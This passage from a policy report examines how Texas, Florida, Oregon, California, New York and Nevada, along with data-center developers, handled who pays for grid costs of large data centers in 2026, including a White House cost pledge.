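The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates the grid for most of Texas, and the Public Utility Commission of Texas oversees ERCOT. The governor appoints the commissioners.

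On 10 June 2026, six weeks before the EPA event, Abbott wrote to the heads of both bodies. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans* (2026) lists his instructions:

- The commission must make data centers pay the whole cost of the electric infrastructure that serves them.
- The commission and ERCOT must identify other ways to protect households and small businesses, and report to him by 17 July.
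- The commission must "initiate action" by 31 July to reduce what households pay for transmission.

He also promised to seek legislation in the session that begins in January 2027. According to *Texas Gov. Greg Abbott Calls for Sweeping Legislative Action on Data Centers* (Warner, Thornton and Belcher, 2026), he wanted the legislature to write the commission's cost rules into law, make data centers add to the state's power supply, and repeal their sales tax exemptions. Data centers would also have to report their electricity and water use every year, cool their servers with less water, and limit noise and other effects on neighbors. Putting the cost rules into law would keep a later commission from weakening them.

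State law already required much of the work in Abbott's directive. Senate Bill 6, which Abbott signed in June 2025, set requirements for disclosure and curtailment (cutting power use when the grid is short) for customers of 75 megawatts or more, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. The law also gave the commission until 31 December 2026 to study and change how Texas divides the costs of its grid, according to E&E News' *Texas governor talks tough on data centers, calls for clampdown*. Abbott's July deadline to start reducing transmission costs fell five months before the legislature's deadline to finish this closely related work.

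Lawmakers had also wanted to discourage speculative projects. A Texas House version of the bill would have let a developer prove its financial commitment by posting security for each megawatt requested or by paying for construction in advance.

Abbott released the two agencies' reply on 24 July, the day after the White House announced his signature. He said the agencies were "putting that direction into action" and did not mention the pledge (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers*, 2026). The Texas Tribune (2026) found that most of the policies in the reply had begun before his directive, in response to the 2025 law.

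The main steps, in order, were these:

| Date | Step | Effect on who pays |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Senate Bill 6 becomes law | Orders a new division of grid costs by 31 December 2026 |
| Spring 2026 | Commission adopts a rule on data centers beside existing power plants | Limits the diversion of existing supply; does not divide grid costs |
| 18 June 2026 | Commission approves a new process for connection requests | May reduce building for projects that never open |
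| 9 July 2026 | Commission adopts reliability standards | None directly; aimed at preventing blackouts |
| 24 July 2026 | Commission publishes a proposed rule on transmission costs | Would charge data centers for their connections |
| 3 August 2026 | Abbott orders an audit and pauses grid approvals | May reduce building for projects that never open |
| 18 September 2026 | Commission adopts connection standards | Sets entry terms, softer than those first proposed |

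The commission had finished the first of its rules months before the directive, and the Texas Secretary of State (2026) published it in spring. The rule applies when a data center locates beside an existing power plant and could take electricity that the plant had been supplying to other customers. The commission approved the June process eight days after Abbott's letter, too soon for the letter to explain it. Walton (2026) reports that the first group of projects to go through the process would be called "Batch Zero."

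The Texas commission unanimously adopted the July reliability standards to avoid cascading power outages, according to *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* (Webb, 2026). The standards help households, which would lose power in such an outage, but they do not stop a cost shift.

### Who would pay under the Texas proposal

The transmission rule the commission proposed on 24 July bears most directly on the pledge. *Who Pays for the High-Powered Grid that Data Centers Need?* (Masum, 2026) explains how it would work. Before connecting, a large customer would state the most power it expected to use at the site, and this figure would set its minimum bill. Billing would start when the power was ready, even if the data center was not yet using any, and would continue for at least 20 years.

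The customer would also have to pay a deposit before ERCOT finished studying the project. If the customer withdrew, the utility would deduct what it had already spent. The customer would get back a fifth of the remainder, and the rest would help hold down other customers' transmission rates. A data center that ran at full size for five years would get its deposit back.

The data center would pay in cash for the lines and substation equipment that connect its site, and the utility could not recover those costs from anyone else. This is close to what the pledge's signers promise, but stricter because the data center could not simply withdraw.

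Connecting a large data center may also require upgrading the lines that lead toward its area. Masum writes that the proposal does not settle whether the data center would pay for those upgrades directly or whether the cost would go into everyone's rates. Abbott had told the commission to make data centers "fully fund" the infrastructure they need. If that covers only the connection, other customers could still pay for a large part of the expansion.

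The governor's July announcement lists making data centers pay for the transmission lines that utilities build for them and help reduce household bills among actions "taken and underway," although the commission had only published the proposal that day. Joshua Rhodes, an energy researcher at the University of Texas, told The Texas Tribune a few days later that the question of how large users would pay for infrastructure was "not fully resolved yet."

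The announcement lists three recommendations from the agencies for legislation: extending a law against foreign control of critical infrastructure to large data centers, clarifying the state's authority to set reliability requirements, and making data centers register with the commission and ERCOT. The commission's chairman, Thomas Gleeson, also wanted regulators to be able to contact data centers directly in an emergency, since ERCOT currently has to go through the utility. These changes would help the agencies manage the grid, but they would not resolve the cost question either, which is on Abbott's list for the legislature.

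### The August pause

On 3 August, eleven days after the EPA event, Abbott ordered the commission and ERCOT to audit every data center project seeking a grid connection. No more projects could move forward until the audit was finished. Webb (2026), in *Texas governor puts data center grid approvals on hold*, called it a "striking reversal" by a governor who was up for reelection in November.

Governor Abbott's pause on data center interconnections in Texas is the clearest new action by a signing governor after the July event. The stated reason was the volume of requests. According to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026), customers had asked for 474 gigawatts of new power by August, about 90% of it for data centers. The total in June was 438 gigawatts. The August total was more than five times the highest demand the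 Texas grid had ever met, and nobody expected all of it to materialize.

An audit can protect households from stranded costs. If ERCOT can identify developers that lack land, financing or a customer, utilities are less likely to build lines for them. But an audit doesn't determine who pays for the lines that serve real projects. Abbott told the auditors to examine how far data centers were "paying their own way," though Masum notes that this referred to tax breaks, grants and other public assistance. The cost of grid work was still left to the proposed rule.

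ERCOT had already planned to audit some of the projects before Abbott changed the schedule and added requirements, according to ABC13's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026). ERCOT officials told the commission that the audit would cover 250 to 300 projects with about 200 gigawatts of demand, which is more than twice the grid's record peak. ERCOT suspended the Batch Zero notices it had planned to send on 7 August and aimed to finish the audit by December, according to Walton's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026).

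While approvals were on hold, the commission eased the conditions for future ones. On 18 September it adopted connection standards that it had first proposed in March. DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, reports that the commission dropped a non-refundable fee and gave projects longer to reach the milestones for switching on. There may be good reasons for this, since a late transformer can delay a serious developer. But the fee was a simple way to discourage speculative requests, and Abbott's appointees dropped it less than two months after he had promised to protect consumers "to the greatest extent possible."

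### Data centers and the Texas election

Many of the governors signed as data centers were becoming a political problem for Republicans. *Trump expands pledge aimed at shielding consumers from energy cost hikes* (Boak, 2026) described opposition from both parties before the midterm elections over water, land and the environment, as well as energy bills. The opposition had reached rural Texas, a Republican stronghold, where it led to frustration with Abbott.

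His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, used the issue against him. "We're all footing the bill," she said. "There are no rules." She was wrong about the rules, since Texas had a 2025 law and several rules under it. Her claim about the bill had more merit, because the commission had not decided who would pay for the wider grid.

Hinojosa defeated Abbott on 3 November and became the first Democrat to win the governorship since 1990, according to AP's *Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeats Greg Abbott in historic Texas governor upset* (2026). Kearney and Crooks reported in *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor's race* (2026) that she had called for a statewide moratorium in the last weeks of the campaign and vowed to "stop the data center takeover."

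The evidence that data centers caused Abbott's defeat is thin. He had led by 6 and 7 points in summer polls, which fits a late issue hurting him but also fits a national swing against Republicans. Calvin Jillson, a political scientist at Southern Methodist University, favored the second explanation, saying that Abbott had made no particular mistake other than being "a visible member of Team Red" (Radcliffe, 2026, *Gina Hinojosa beats Greg Abbott, delivering Democrats' Texas dream*). Neither the pledge nor the pause neutralized the issue, since Hinojosa kept campaigning on it to the end.

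Abbott's promise lapses when he leaves office in January, six months after the White House announced it. The rules his commission has adopted will remain, as will most of the commissioners. According to *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused* (Foxhall, 2026), Hinojosa wants a moratorium until the legislature meets in January to pass what she calls "real protections." She and Abbott may largely agree on cost, because he also asked lawmakers to make data centers pay for their infrastructure. Stopping construction in the meantime goes well beyond the pledge, whose signers promised to keep building.

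Some of the state's review work resumed before she took office. State environmental regulators had begun considering data center permits again by 18 November, according to *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (Rains, 2026). A project with an environmental permit must still go through ERCOT's process to get a place on the grid.

The utility commission has approved at least one arrangement that closely resembles the pledge. El Paso Electric, which serves a corner of Texas outside the ERCOT grid, will build a $500 million gas plant for a Meta data center. Walton (2026), in *Texas PUC approves El Paso Electric’s $500M gas plant to serve Meta*, reported on 4 December that Meta must pay all the plant's costs. The plant will start operating in 2027 without a connection to the wider grid, which makes its costs easy to separate from those of other customers. It could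 connect later, which would make it harder for regulators to work out which costs belong to Meta. When they approved the plant, the regulators called on state lawmakers to address the cost issue.

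## Governors outside the pledge and the laws they chose instead

In July 2026, the White House announced that 23 governors had joined the pledge. The other 27 were three Republicans and all 24 Democrats. Some of them had already gone further than the pledge. Florida's governor had signed a law on who pays to serve very large electricity customers, and New York's had ordered a one-year pause on approvals of large data centers.

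### Who declined and who was not asked

States Newsroom wrote that Ron DeSantis of Florida, Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire and Phil Scott of Vermont "declined to sign," which implies that the White House asked them. Straight Arrow News' *Trump expanding pledge to keep AI data centers from costing Americans more* reported only that they "have not signed." Neither outlet reported a reason from any of the three governors. The governors' other decisions and remarks in 2026 show that they disagreed with one another about data centers.

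DeSantis wanted tighter limits on the industry than the Trump administration did. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Divide Florida Republicans and Trump Administration* describes him leading a push to rein in AI companies and restrict data center development, most of which made little progress in the 2026 legislative session. The law on power costs did pass, and he signed it on 7 May. He may have seen no use for a voluntary pledge after that, though the governors of Utah and Missouri signed it despite having laws of their own.

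On 20 August, four weeks after the EPA event, Ayotte told a Rotary Club in Portsmouth that putting a data center in New Hampshire made no sense "in terms of energy, environment or location" and that she would support a moratorium. According to NHPR's *Ayotte says she now supports a moratorium on data centers* (2026), she had asked the head of ISO New England, the grid operator for six states, how data centers affect prices. She said he told her the whole region could perhaps take one, though not a massive one, without prices going up.

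If that is right, a data center in New England could pay for every wire and substation it needed and still raise other people's bills, because it would compete with them for scarce power. Under the pledge, companies are supposed to add new supply, but that helps only if they can build it about as fast as they build the data centers.

On 28 May, Scott vetoed H.727, a Vermont bill on data center development that had passed the state Senate 26 to 3. He argued in his veto letter (Vermont Business Magazine, *Scott vetoes data center bill H.727*) that existing land-use law, the utility commission and environmental permits already gave the state enough control. He also feared that the bill would set a precedent for other energy-intensive industries, such as semiconductor manufacturing, and drive jobs to other states.

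Supporters saw the bill as protection for a small grid. An advocate quoted in Conservation Law Foundation's *Governor Scott Vetoes Bill Protecting Vermonters from Unchecked Data Center Development* (2026) said that some data centers use more power than all of Vermont. The House voted 83 to 52 to override the veto, short of the required two-thirds, and every Republican present sided with the governor. Scott remained open to a narrower bill, closer to the version the House had first passed.

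Most Democratic governors cannot be said to have refused the pledge. Spokespeople for Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania and Wes Moore of Maryland told NOTUS that the White House had not invited them to sign. Both governors had joined an earlier agreement with the White House on power costs in PJM, so the administration knew how to contact them. Guillén (2026), in *Trump expands data center power price pledge*, also reported Democratic governors saying they had heard nothing from the White House. The all-Republican list of signatories is therefore poor evidence of what Democrats think of the pledge's principle.

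At least one governor outside the pledge had endorsed a very similar idea. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York said that data centers "have to pay their fair share for the power they use" and should produce their own, according to Bloomberg Government's *Governors Target High Energy Costs, Tout Affordability Efforts*. Trump made nearly the same demand in his State of the Union address a month later. By July, Hochul had gone further and paused data center projects.

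### Florida's law

Florida's Senate Bill 484 took effect on 1 July 2026. It is based on a finding that a customer with unusually large electricity demand at one site imposes "a disproportionate risk" on everyone else who pays for the grid. The law requires the state's utility regulator, the Florida Public Service Commission, to develop and enforce rates and policies that reduce this risk and prevent costs from being shifted to other customers.

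Utilities must take reasonable steps to make every such customer pay "its own full cost of service," as quoted by the Miami Herald. That includes the cost of connecting the customer and operating the equipment that serves it. Food & Water Watch's *FL PSC Punts on Ratepayer Protection by Considering Duke's Data Center Loophole* adds that the law expressly keeps the extra generation and transmission costs of data centers off other customers' bills. Utilities had until 1 October 2026 to file large-load tariffs, according to FSU College of Law's *Who Pays for the Grid?*, and the law also covers when they may cut a large customer's power to keep the grid stable.

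The utility has the legal duty, and the data center pays because the utility's tariff requires it to. If a utility files weak terms, the commission can reject them. If a data center leaves early or stops paying, the tariff and its contract determine what it owes.

Florida's commission is better able to enforce such a law than Maryland's would be. Florida's big utilities own most of their power plants and do not belong to a multi-state grid operator like PJM, so they are charged little for costs from other states under a formula the commission cannot change.

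Walt Trierweiler heads the Office of Public Counsel, which represents customers of Florida's investor-owned utilities before the commission. In an interview for *How does a new law protect Floridians from footing data center electric* (Meszaros, 2026), he called SB 484 "the first customer protection statute in the United States" of its kind, though Oregon, Utah and Missouri had passed laws with a similar purpose in 2025. His office was also the first to argue that a utility was ignoring the Florida law.

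### Duke Energy's plan

Duke Energy Florida asked the commission to approve a large-load tariff in September 2025, before the legislature passed SB 484. That tariff included a separate rate schedule for large customers. Duke withdrew it in April 2026, after the bill had passed, and two days later filed a new plan that it said complied with the bill. The new plan left the separate rate for later.

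A memo by the commission's staff, Guffey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Petition for a limited proceeding to approve large load tariff*, sets out the terms. They would apply to new customers who expect to need at least 50 megawatts at one location. Each would have to:

- sign a contract with a minimum length and a minimum monthly bill
- pay the full estimated cost of extending service to the site, in advance
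- pay a non-refundable "system impact fee"
- post security, and accept set terms for leaving early

Duke would charge these customers its existing business rates until its next rate case, when it expects to create a class for them. The settlement behind Duke's current base rates runs through the end of 2027, so the new class might not exist before 2028.

The missing rate matters because a minimum bill only guarantees that a data center pays the rate, which may be too low. Suppose, as an invented example, that Duke's existing business rate collects $100 a year per kilowatt of demand toward power plants, based on the average cost of plants built over several decades, and that a new plant costs $180 a year per kilowatt. A 100-megawatt data center would pay $10 million a year toward power plants while adding $18 million a year in costs. The minimum bill would secure the $10 million even if the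 servers never ran. The other $8 million would go into the total that the commission divides among all customers in the next rate case.

Trierweiler's office and Florida Rising, an advocacy group, asked the Florida Public Service Commission in May to dismiss the plan, arguing that it did not meet the law's requirements. The commission refused on 28 July, holding in its *Order Denying Office of Public Counsel's and Florida Rising, Inc.'s Joint Motion* (2026) that the case raised questions of fact that needed a hearing. The order left open whether the plan was lawful.

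At the hearing on 25 August, Trierweiler said the plan "doesn't attempt to comply with the most basic provisions" of the law. Duke answered that its contract terms were enough to protect other customers without a new rate (DiGangi, 2026, *Duke Energy Florida asks to punt on rate for large load customers*). It also said its shareholders, not its customers, would cover the loss if a large data center could not pay (Meszaros, 2026, *Florida utility regulators will decide if Duke Energy's data center tariff protects*).

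One reason to wait is that a utility normally presents the cost study a new class needs in a rate case. Another is that a data center that signs a contract in 2026 may not draw much power before 2028. But the developer would sign without knowing its eventual rate, and would have a strong reason to fight a higher one later. The promise about shareholders protects customers most if the commission writes it into its order, since utilities ordinarily ask customers to pay for equipment that nobody ends up using.

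Duke Energy joined the White House pledge, which includes a commitment to separate rates, on 23 July. A month later, its Florida subsidiary asked regulators not to set a separate rate yet. This didn't break the pledge, which has no deadline, but it shows that joining didn't commit Duke to acting quickly. Florida households were relying on the law and on Trierweiler's office to raise the question.

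The staff gave the commissioners three options on 22 October: approve the plan, reject it, or reject it and let Duke file a modified version. They also recommended changing three parts of it. One part limits the plan to "firm" load, meaning power the utility has agreed not to interrupt, so a data center that accepted interruptions for part of its demand might avoid the terms altogether. The other two changes concerned the security customers must post and which contract terms count as material when Duke negotiates them.

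The commissioners, whom the governor appoints, were due to vote on 3 November. It is unclear how they voted. Florida's other utilities also have to file tariffs under the law, and they will look to the Duke decision to see how strictly the commission interprets it.

### Oregon and California

Oregon acted a year before Florida, when Governor Tina Kotek signed the POWER Act (House Bill 3546) in 2025. The law requires the utility commission to put data centers that can use more than 20 megawatts in their own customer class, which directly addresses the question Duke wanted to postpone. Regulators can then see what data centers cost to serve and set their rates accordingly, instead of averaging those costs with the costs of serving factories and hospitals.

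The Oregon law also requires these customers to sign contracts of at least ten years and to pay a minimum amount throughout, even if they use no power or shut down. The threshold is low enough to cover many ordinary data centers as well as the giant ones built for AI. However, the law applies only to investor-owned utilities, and some of Oregon's largest data centers buy their power from customer-owned cooperatives.

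California has done less. Senate Bill 57, introduced in 2025, would originally have created a special tariff for large data centers. The enacted version only authorizes the state's utility commission to study whether data centers shift costs to other customers, and it doesn't require data centers to pay anything.

### New York's pause

In mid-July 2026, Hochul signed an executive order that stops large data center projects for a year. New York was the first state to do this, though progressives in Congress had already proposed a national moratorium.

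The order pauses approval of proposed and pending data centers that would use 50 megawatts or more while the state begins to review how to protect the public, according to NYPIRG, a consumer and environmental advocacy group in New York. Data centers that are already running can continue, and developers could still seek approval for smaller ones.

Both houses of the legislature had passed, by wide margins, a bill that went further than Hochul's order. It would cover projects of 20 megawatts or more and add broader regulatory requirements. Hochul had not acted on the bill when she signed her order. A governor can change or withdraw an executive order without the legislature, which would have to vote to repeal a law.

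The order prevents new cost shifts from the projects it covers by stopping those projects, which the state does by withholding approval. It does not require anyone to pay for anything. Unless New York has a rule on who pays for the grid when the year ends, the same projects will return under the old terms.

The measures compare with the pledge as follows:

| Measure | Who must pay | For what | If someone does not comply |
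|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledge | Companies that signed | New power supply and grid upgrades for their data centers | No penalty |
| Florida, SB 484 | Each very large customer, through its utility's tariff | Its full cost of service | Commission can reject the utility's tariff; the contract sets what a departing customer owes |
| Oregon, POWER Act | Data centers above 20 megawatts served by investor-owned utilities | The cost of serving their class, with a minimum payment for at least ten years | Customer still owes the minimum payments |
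| California, SB 57 | Nobody | Nothing; allows a study of cost shifts | Not applicable |
| New York, executive order | Nobody | Nothing; pauses projects of 50 megawatts or more | State withholds approval |

### Whether a law protects households better

Unlike a pledge, a law covers data centers whose owners never signed anything, and it stays in force when a governor leaves. The terms of DeSantis and several governors who signed the pledge end in January 2027, but SB 484 will remain until the legislature changes it.

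A statute also gives consumer advocates something to enforce. Trierweiler could ask the commission to reject Duke's plan because a statute required more. If the commission approves a plan that he believes is unlawful, he can appeal to the Florida Supreme Court. Courts are more willing to decide whether a commission has misread a law than to revisit how it divides costs. An advocate in Montana could cite Governor Gianforte's signature on the pledge at a hearing, but the commission could ignore it.

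The comparison is closer when a commission has already approved a strong tariff. AEP Ohio's large-load tariff has been in effect since July 2025, and it binds the data centers it covers whether or not they signed the pledge. Almost four months after Florida's law took effect, commission staff were still proposing changes to Duke's terms. In October 2026, AEP Ohio's households were probably better protected from the costs of a data center that never opened than Duke's households in Florida, even though only Florida had a new law.

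Applying a law still requires judgment. Florida's utilities must "reasonably" ensure that large customers cover their own costs, and its commission must reduce the risk to others "as much as possible." The governors' addendum to the pledge has a similar phrase, but in Florida the commission has to apply those words to a particular tariff, explain its decision and defend it in court if someone appeals.

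A household's protection comes from the tariff, but a law makes a good tariff more likely and harder to weaken later. Oregon's law is firmer than Florida's on one point, because it fixes the separate class and the ten-year minimum in statute. A commission friendlier to the industry could later lower the charges but not drop those two requirements.

### What a halt costs

A pause protects households from new data centers, but it also means going without what those data centers would have contributed, which can include local taxes and, if a data center pays more than it costs to serve, lower rates for everyone else. At the EPA event, Governor Jeff Landry of Louisiana said that Richland Parish's agreement with Meta had brought in enough revenue to give teachers there five-figure bonuses, NOTUS reported. A New York school district that would have hosted such a project gets no revenue from it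 during the pause, and may get none afterward if the developer goes to another state.

The loss from a one-year pause may be modest, because large data centers often wait years for a grid connection and a developer with a serious project in New York might lose less than twelve months. Investors may worry more about whether the state will extend the pause. If extra review could drive investment away, as Scott argued against the Vermont bill, a complete stop is more likely to. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, criticized Hochul's order and called data centers the future.

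However, households can spend decades paying for a grid upgrade that the state approves in a hurry. A short delay could be worthwhile if New York uses the year to adopt terms like Oregon's and avoid that. If it adopts nothing, the state will have given up a year of investment and only postponed the cost shifts.

Ayotte's proposal has a different weakness, which is that a moratorium in New Hampshire would not stop Massachusetts or Connecticut from approving a large data center. New Hampshire shares a wholesale power market with five other states, and Ayotte herself said that one large data center anywhere in New England could raise prices. If another state approved one, New Hampshire households would pay the higher price for power while that state collected the taxes.

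## How data center developers and operators responded

The companies that the White House labels "Data Center" on its November list include Google, a warehouse landlord and several bitcoin miners. They pose different risks to households because only some of them could keep paying a utility through a bad decade.

### Kinds of developer

| Kind of company | Signers | What it provides | If a tenant or customer leaves |
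|---|---|---|---|
| Colocation company | Equinix, Digital Realty | Space, power and cooling for many tenants in one building | The other tenants keep paying |
| Wholesale developer | QTS, Vantage, Aligned | Whole buildings or sites, often for one tenant | The site may earn nothing until a new tenant arrives |
| AI cloud company | CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda | Computing time on its own AI chips | Chips sit idle while rent and loan payments continue |
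| Bitcoin miner moving into AI | Core Scientific, CleanSpark | Sites that already have a large grid connection | It may go back to mining, if bitcoin prices allow |
| Property investor | Prologis | Land and buildings | It may reuse the building as a warehouse, which needs far less power |

The categories overlap. Digital Realty also leases large blocks of space to single tenants, and Crusoe both rents out computing time and builds data centers, including one in Abilene, Texas, with its own power plant. One signer can be another's tenant. CoreWeave, for example, rents space from Core Scientific and rents computing time to AI companies, so two companies may stand between the utility and the company whose software uses the electricity.

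Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, is not on the November list, although its rivals Google and OpenAI are. In a February 2026 statement, before Trump announced the pledge, Anthropic promised to pay for the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers and to cover the increases in consumers' electricity prices that the data centers cause. The second promise is also voluntary, but it goes beyond the pledge's five commitments, none of which requires a company to compensate households for higher market prices. Anthropic also gets much of its computing from Amazon and Google, which both signed the pledge.

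Several developers are also missing from the list, including Tract, Novva and Fleet, which all have large projects in Nevada. The list doesn't show which companies the White House approached, so a company's absence is not evidence that it refused.

### When the developer is the utility's customer

When a technology company leases a data center, the developer often signs the power contract, posts the collateral and recovers the cost through the lease. A tenant that takes a whole building typically pays for power as a separate charge, while a colocation tenant may pay a single price that includes it.

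Developers often sign through a subsidiary created for one site. New Project Media's *NV Energy seeks large-load approvals for AWS, Prologis, Novva, and Fleet* reports that in several contracts with Nevada's largest utility, Prologis is doing business as VIP Landco LLC, Novva is using Novva Las Vegas, LLC and a subsidiary, and Fleet is using two companies with names like "PR RNO Property Owner I, LLC." Developers have ordinary reasons for this, since lenders prefer to finance one site without taking on the risks of the others. But if the subsidiary runs out of money, the utility generally cannot collect from the parent unless the parent has guaranteed the contract.

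In a hypothetical example, a utility spends $300 million on lines and a substation for one data center. The developer's subsidiary agrees to pay $35 million a year for 15 years, enough to repay the cost with a return and cover upkeep. The subsidiary also arranges for a bank to pay the utility up to $70 million, or two years of payments, if the subsidiary defaults. An AI cloud company leases the whole building.

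After five years the tenant goes bankrupt and stops paying rent. The subsidiary has no other income, so it soon stops paying the utility, which is still owed $350 million over the next ten years. The utility collects the $70 million from the bank. It can sue for the other $280 million, but the subsidiary owns little besides the building, and the lender that financed the building probably has first claim on it. If the parent gave no guarantee, either the utility's shareholders or its other customers will cover most of the unpaid amount.

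The loss would be smaller if another data center company took over the site. In 2026 that looked likely, because developers were waiting years for grid connections, which made a building that already had one valuable. However, AI cloud companies are most likely to fail when demand for AI computing falls, which is also when replacement tenants would be hardest to find. A utility with ten such customers could lose several at once. Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner, was in bankruptcy from 2022 to 2024 after a fall in the price of bitcoin hurt miners across the industry.

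Developers also face a risk from tenants that stay in business. If a tenant leases a building for 15 years and the developer's power contract runs for 25, the developer has to find a new tenant for the last ten years or pay the utility itself.

A utility can reduce these risks by asking for more collateral, a guarantee from the developer's parent company, or one from the tenant if the tenant is a company like Microsoft. Each either costs the developer money or weakens its bargaining power. The pledge requires none of them. A developer could sign it in good faith, promise to pay whether or not it uses the power, and still be unable to pay if it lost its only tenant.

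### What developers accepted in Nevada

Hardly anyone in the industry argues that households should pay for data centers. After an April 2026 workshop on large customers, the Arizona Corporation Commission's *Chairman Myers* (2026) reported that all the participants, including data centers and their main trade group, the Data Center Coalition, agreed that large users should pay all the costs they cause. Arizona's governor did not sign the pledge, but developers there had already endorsed its principle.

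Contracts are better evidence of what developers will accept. Nevada has several, and many of the parties are connected to the pledge. Signers include the state's governor, Microsoft, Prologis, the data center company Switch, and Berkshire Hathaway Energy, which owns the utility NV Energy.

On 27 May 2026, NV Energy asked Nevada's utility commission to approve agreements with Amazon, Prologis, Novva and Fleet. According to New Project Media, the Prologis agreements include long-term billing commitments, and a customer that ends one early must give notice and pay the remaining minimum bills. Novva's agreements run for 25 years, allow up to four years to reach full demand, and require it to post security. Fleet's also run for 25 years and require it to pay for at least 90% of the contracted amount.

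These terms are much more specific than the pledge, and NV Energy filed them two months before developers joined the pledge. Novva and Fleet accepted the terms, though neither appears on the White House's list. Most likely, NV Energy asked for such terms and the developers agreed because they needed the power.

NV Energy wants to use a standard version of these agreements for all customers that need new power plants or transmission lines, typically those above 25 megawatts. Its fact sheet, *Large Load Electric Service Agreement* (2026), promises "no cost shifting to existing customers." The commission is considering the standard agreement as part of the utility's long-term resource plan. The Nevada Conservation League's *IRP Tracker* gives mid-December 2026 as the expected date for a decision on the plan.

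Contracts can also be weaker than they look. In January 2026, the commission's staff and the state's consumer advocate, the Bureau of Consumer Protection, objected to NV Energy's rules for customers that use less grid capacity than they requested. According to *BCP and PUCN Combined Comments For Workshop Resulting From Docket 25-08029 Stipulation*, these customers owed a termination charge only if their use fell below 25% of the contracted amount, so a data center could reserve 200 megawatts, use 60 and owe no termination charge. The staff and the advocate wanted a threshold of at least 50% for large projects.

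NV Energy replied that its contracts with large customers already had higher thresholds. BCP and PUCN staff agreed, but wrote that crossing one only led to a meeting between the customer and the utility, and that past meetings had ended with later deadlines or changed power requests, without a charge. The dispute shows why the trigger for a charge matters as much as its size, although a separate minimum bill like Fleet's could still apply.

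### NV Energy's lawsuit against Tract

On 24 July 2026, the day after the event at the EPA, NV Energy sued Tract, a developer that assembles land and power for data center sites. Tract had started private arbitration over the terms of NV Energy's service to two Tract projects near Reno. NV Energy argued that the state commission should decide the matter and that Tract's approach could raise other customers' costs, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada's electric utility is suing a major data center company. Here's why* (2026).

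The two projects could use 2,025 megawatts, almost as much as the 2025 peak demand of all the customers of NV Energy's northern subsidiary (2,073 megawatts). Tract plans to build gas and diesel plants on site, but Straight Arrow's *Data centers want a closed-door deal* reports that the plants would supply less than 400 megawatts and run only until NV Energy could provide more power. Most of the power would have to come from NV Energy, which warned that it might have to raise rates if Tract did not pay more (CBS News' *Nevada energy company sues data center in first-of-its-kind fight*).

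NV Energy says in its complaint that most developers in Nevada accept that a project should pay for the new costs it creates, but "not Tract" (quoted in Oladimeji, 2026, *NV Energy Files Lawsuit Against Tract Over Nevada Data Center Costs*). Tract denied seeking special treatment, said it would pay its "fair share," and accused NV Energy of misstating "the contracts NV Energy signed."

If NV Energy agreed to certain terms and later wanted better ones, Tract has a reason to hold it to the contract, and arbitration is a normal way to do that. Outsiders can't judge which company is right because much of the complaint is redacted.

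The choice of forum affects households. In a commission case, the consumer advocate can question witnesses and argue for stricter terms, but only Tract and NV Energy would take part in private arbitration. An arbitrator could not set household rates, but a ruling that limited what Tract owed could leave NV Energy with costs it would later ask the commission to let it recover from all its customers. Kerrian Conroy of the Energy and Policy Institute, a watchdog group that often criticizes NV Energy, told Straight Arrow that the commission should oversee the agreement so the public could see it.

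Tract did not sign the pledge, so the dispute doesn't show a signer breaking it. But a developer can use the phrases "fair share" and "full cost" while disputing most of the bill.

### Microsoft's request for a tariff

In May 2026, Microsoft instead asked the commission in Nevada for a new rule, which it called a Ratepayer Protection Tariff. The tariff would apply to NV Energy's large customers. Wilden (2026) described the proposal in *Microsoft seeks Nevada tariff to shield ratepayers from data center costs*, an article for the trade publication Utility Dive.

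NV Energy would begin by listing the substations, power lines and power plants needed to serve a particular customer. It would then divide their cost into two parts:

- The *customer contributed share* is the cost that belongs to the customer's project. The customer would pay it in advance or in installments, and would owe a final exit charge if it left before paying in full.
- The *system benefit share* is the cost of whatever also improves the grid for others. NV Energy could ask to add it to the rate base.

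Large customers would also keep paying the standard charges for the existing grid. Energy Central's *Has Microsoft cracked the ratepayer protection code?* adds that a public ledger would track the money from planning to operation. A customer could buy power from another supplier, and NV Energy would count that supply in its plans to avoid building too much.

The effect on households would depend largely on how the commission divided the costs. Suppose a data center needs a $200 million transmission line, and the commission finds that a quarter of the line's benefit goes to other customers. The data center would pay $150 million, and the other $50 million would enter the rate base, so households would pay part of it. If the commission put other customers' share of the benefit at half, $100 million would enter the rate base.

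Microsoft's version is narrower than the pledge it made in March, which requires a company to pay for all the delivery upgrades its data centers need, even if other customers also benefit. Microsoft's version may be fairer, since a town that gets a more reliable supply from a new line has received something worth paying for. But it brings back the disagreement over who benefits, which the pledge's wording avoids.

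NV Energy and its large customers would also both gain from a generous estimate of the system benefit, because the data center would pay less and the utility would earn a return on the amount added to the rate base. They could reopen the question later, since the proposal lets the commission reclassify customer-funded equipment. The commission would have to approve each change, and the public ledger would help the consumer advocate check the figures.

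The tariff also departs from the usual "take-or-pay" contract, in which a customer pays for a set amount of power even if it uses less. Microsoft would instead secure the cost of the new infrastructure. That should prevent most stranded costs if the customer pays in advance. If it pays in installments, other customers still depend on it staying solvent. The developer in the earlier example would then pose much the same risk under this tariff, unless the commission also required strong collateral.

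Microsoft has a commercial interest in the rule because it has already bought land for a data center in NV Energy's territory. The rule would require the commission to review a project within 60 days if the customer paid the whole cost upfront and none of it was classed as a system benefit. Microsoft can raise the money much more easily than a small developer, so the fast track could give it an advantage over competitors. Households would still gain, because upfront payment is the safest arrangement for them.

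Travis Kavulla, head of policy at the energy company Base Power, wrote that the tariff seemed to address concerns about cost shifting while getting data centers power quickly. The energy entrepreneur Jigar Shah saw it as a sign that the practice of charging households for data center infrastructure was ending, according to Energy Central.

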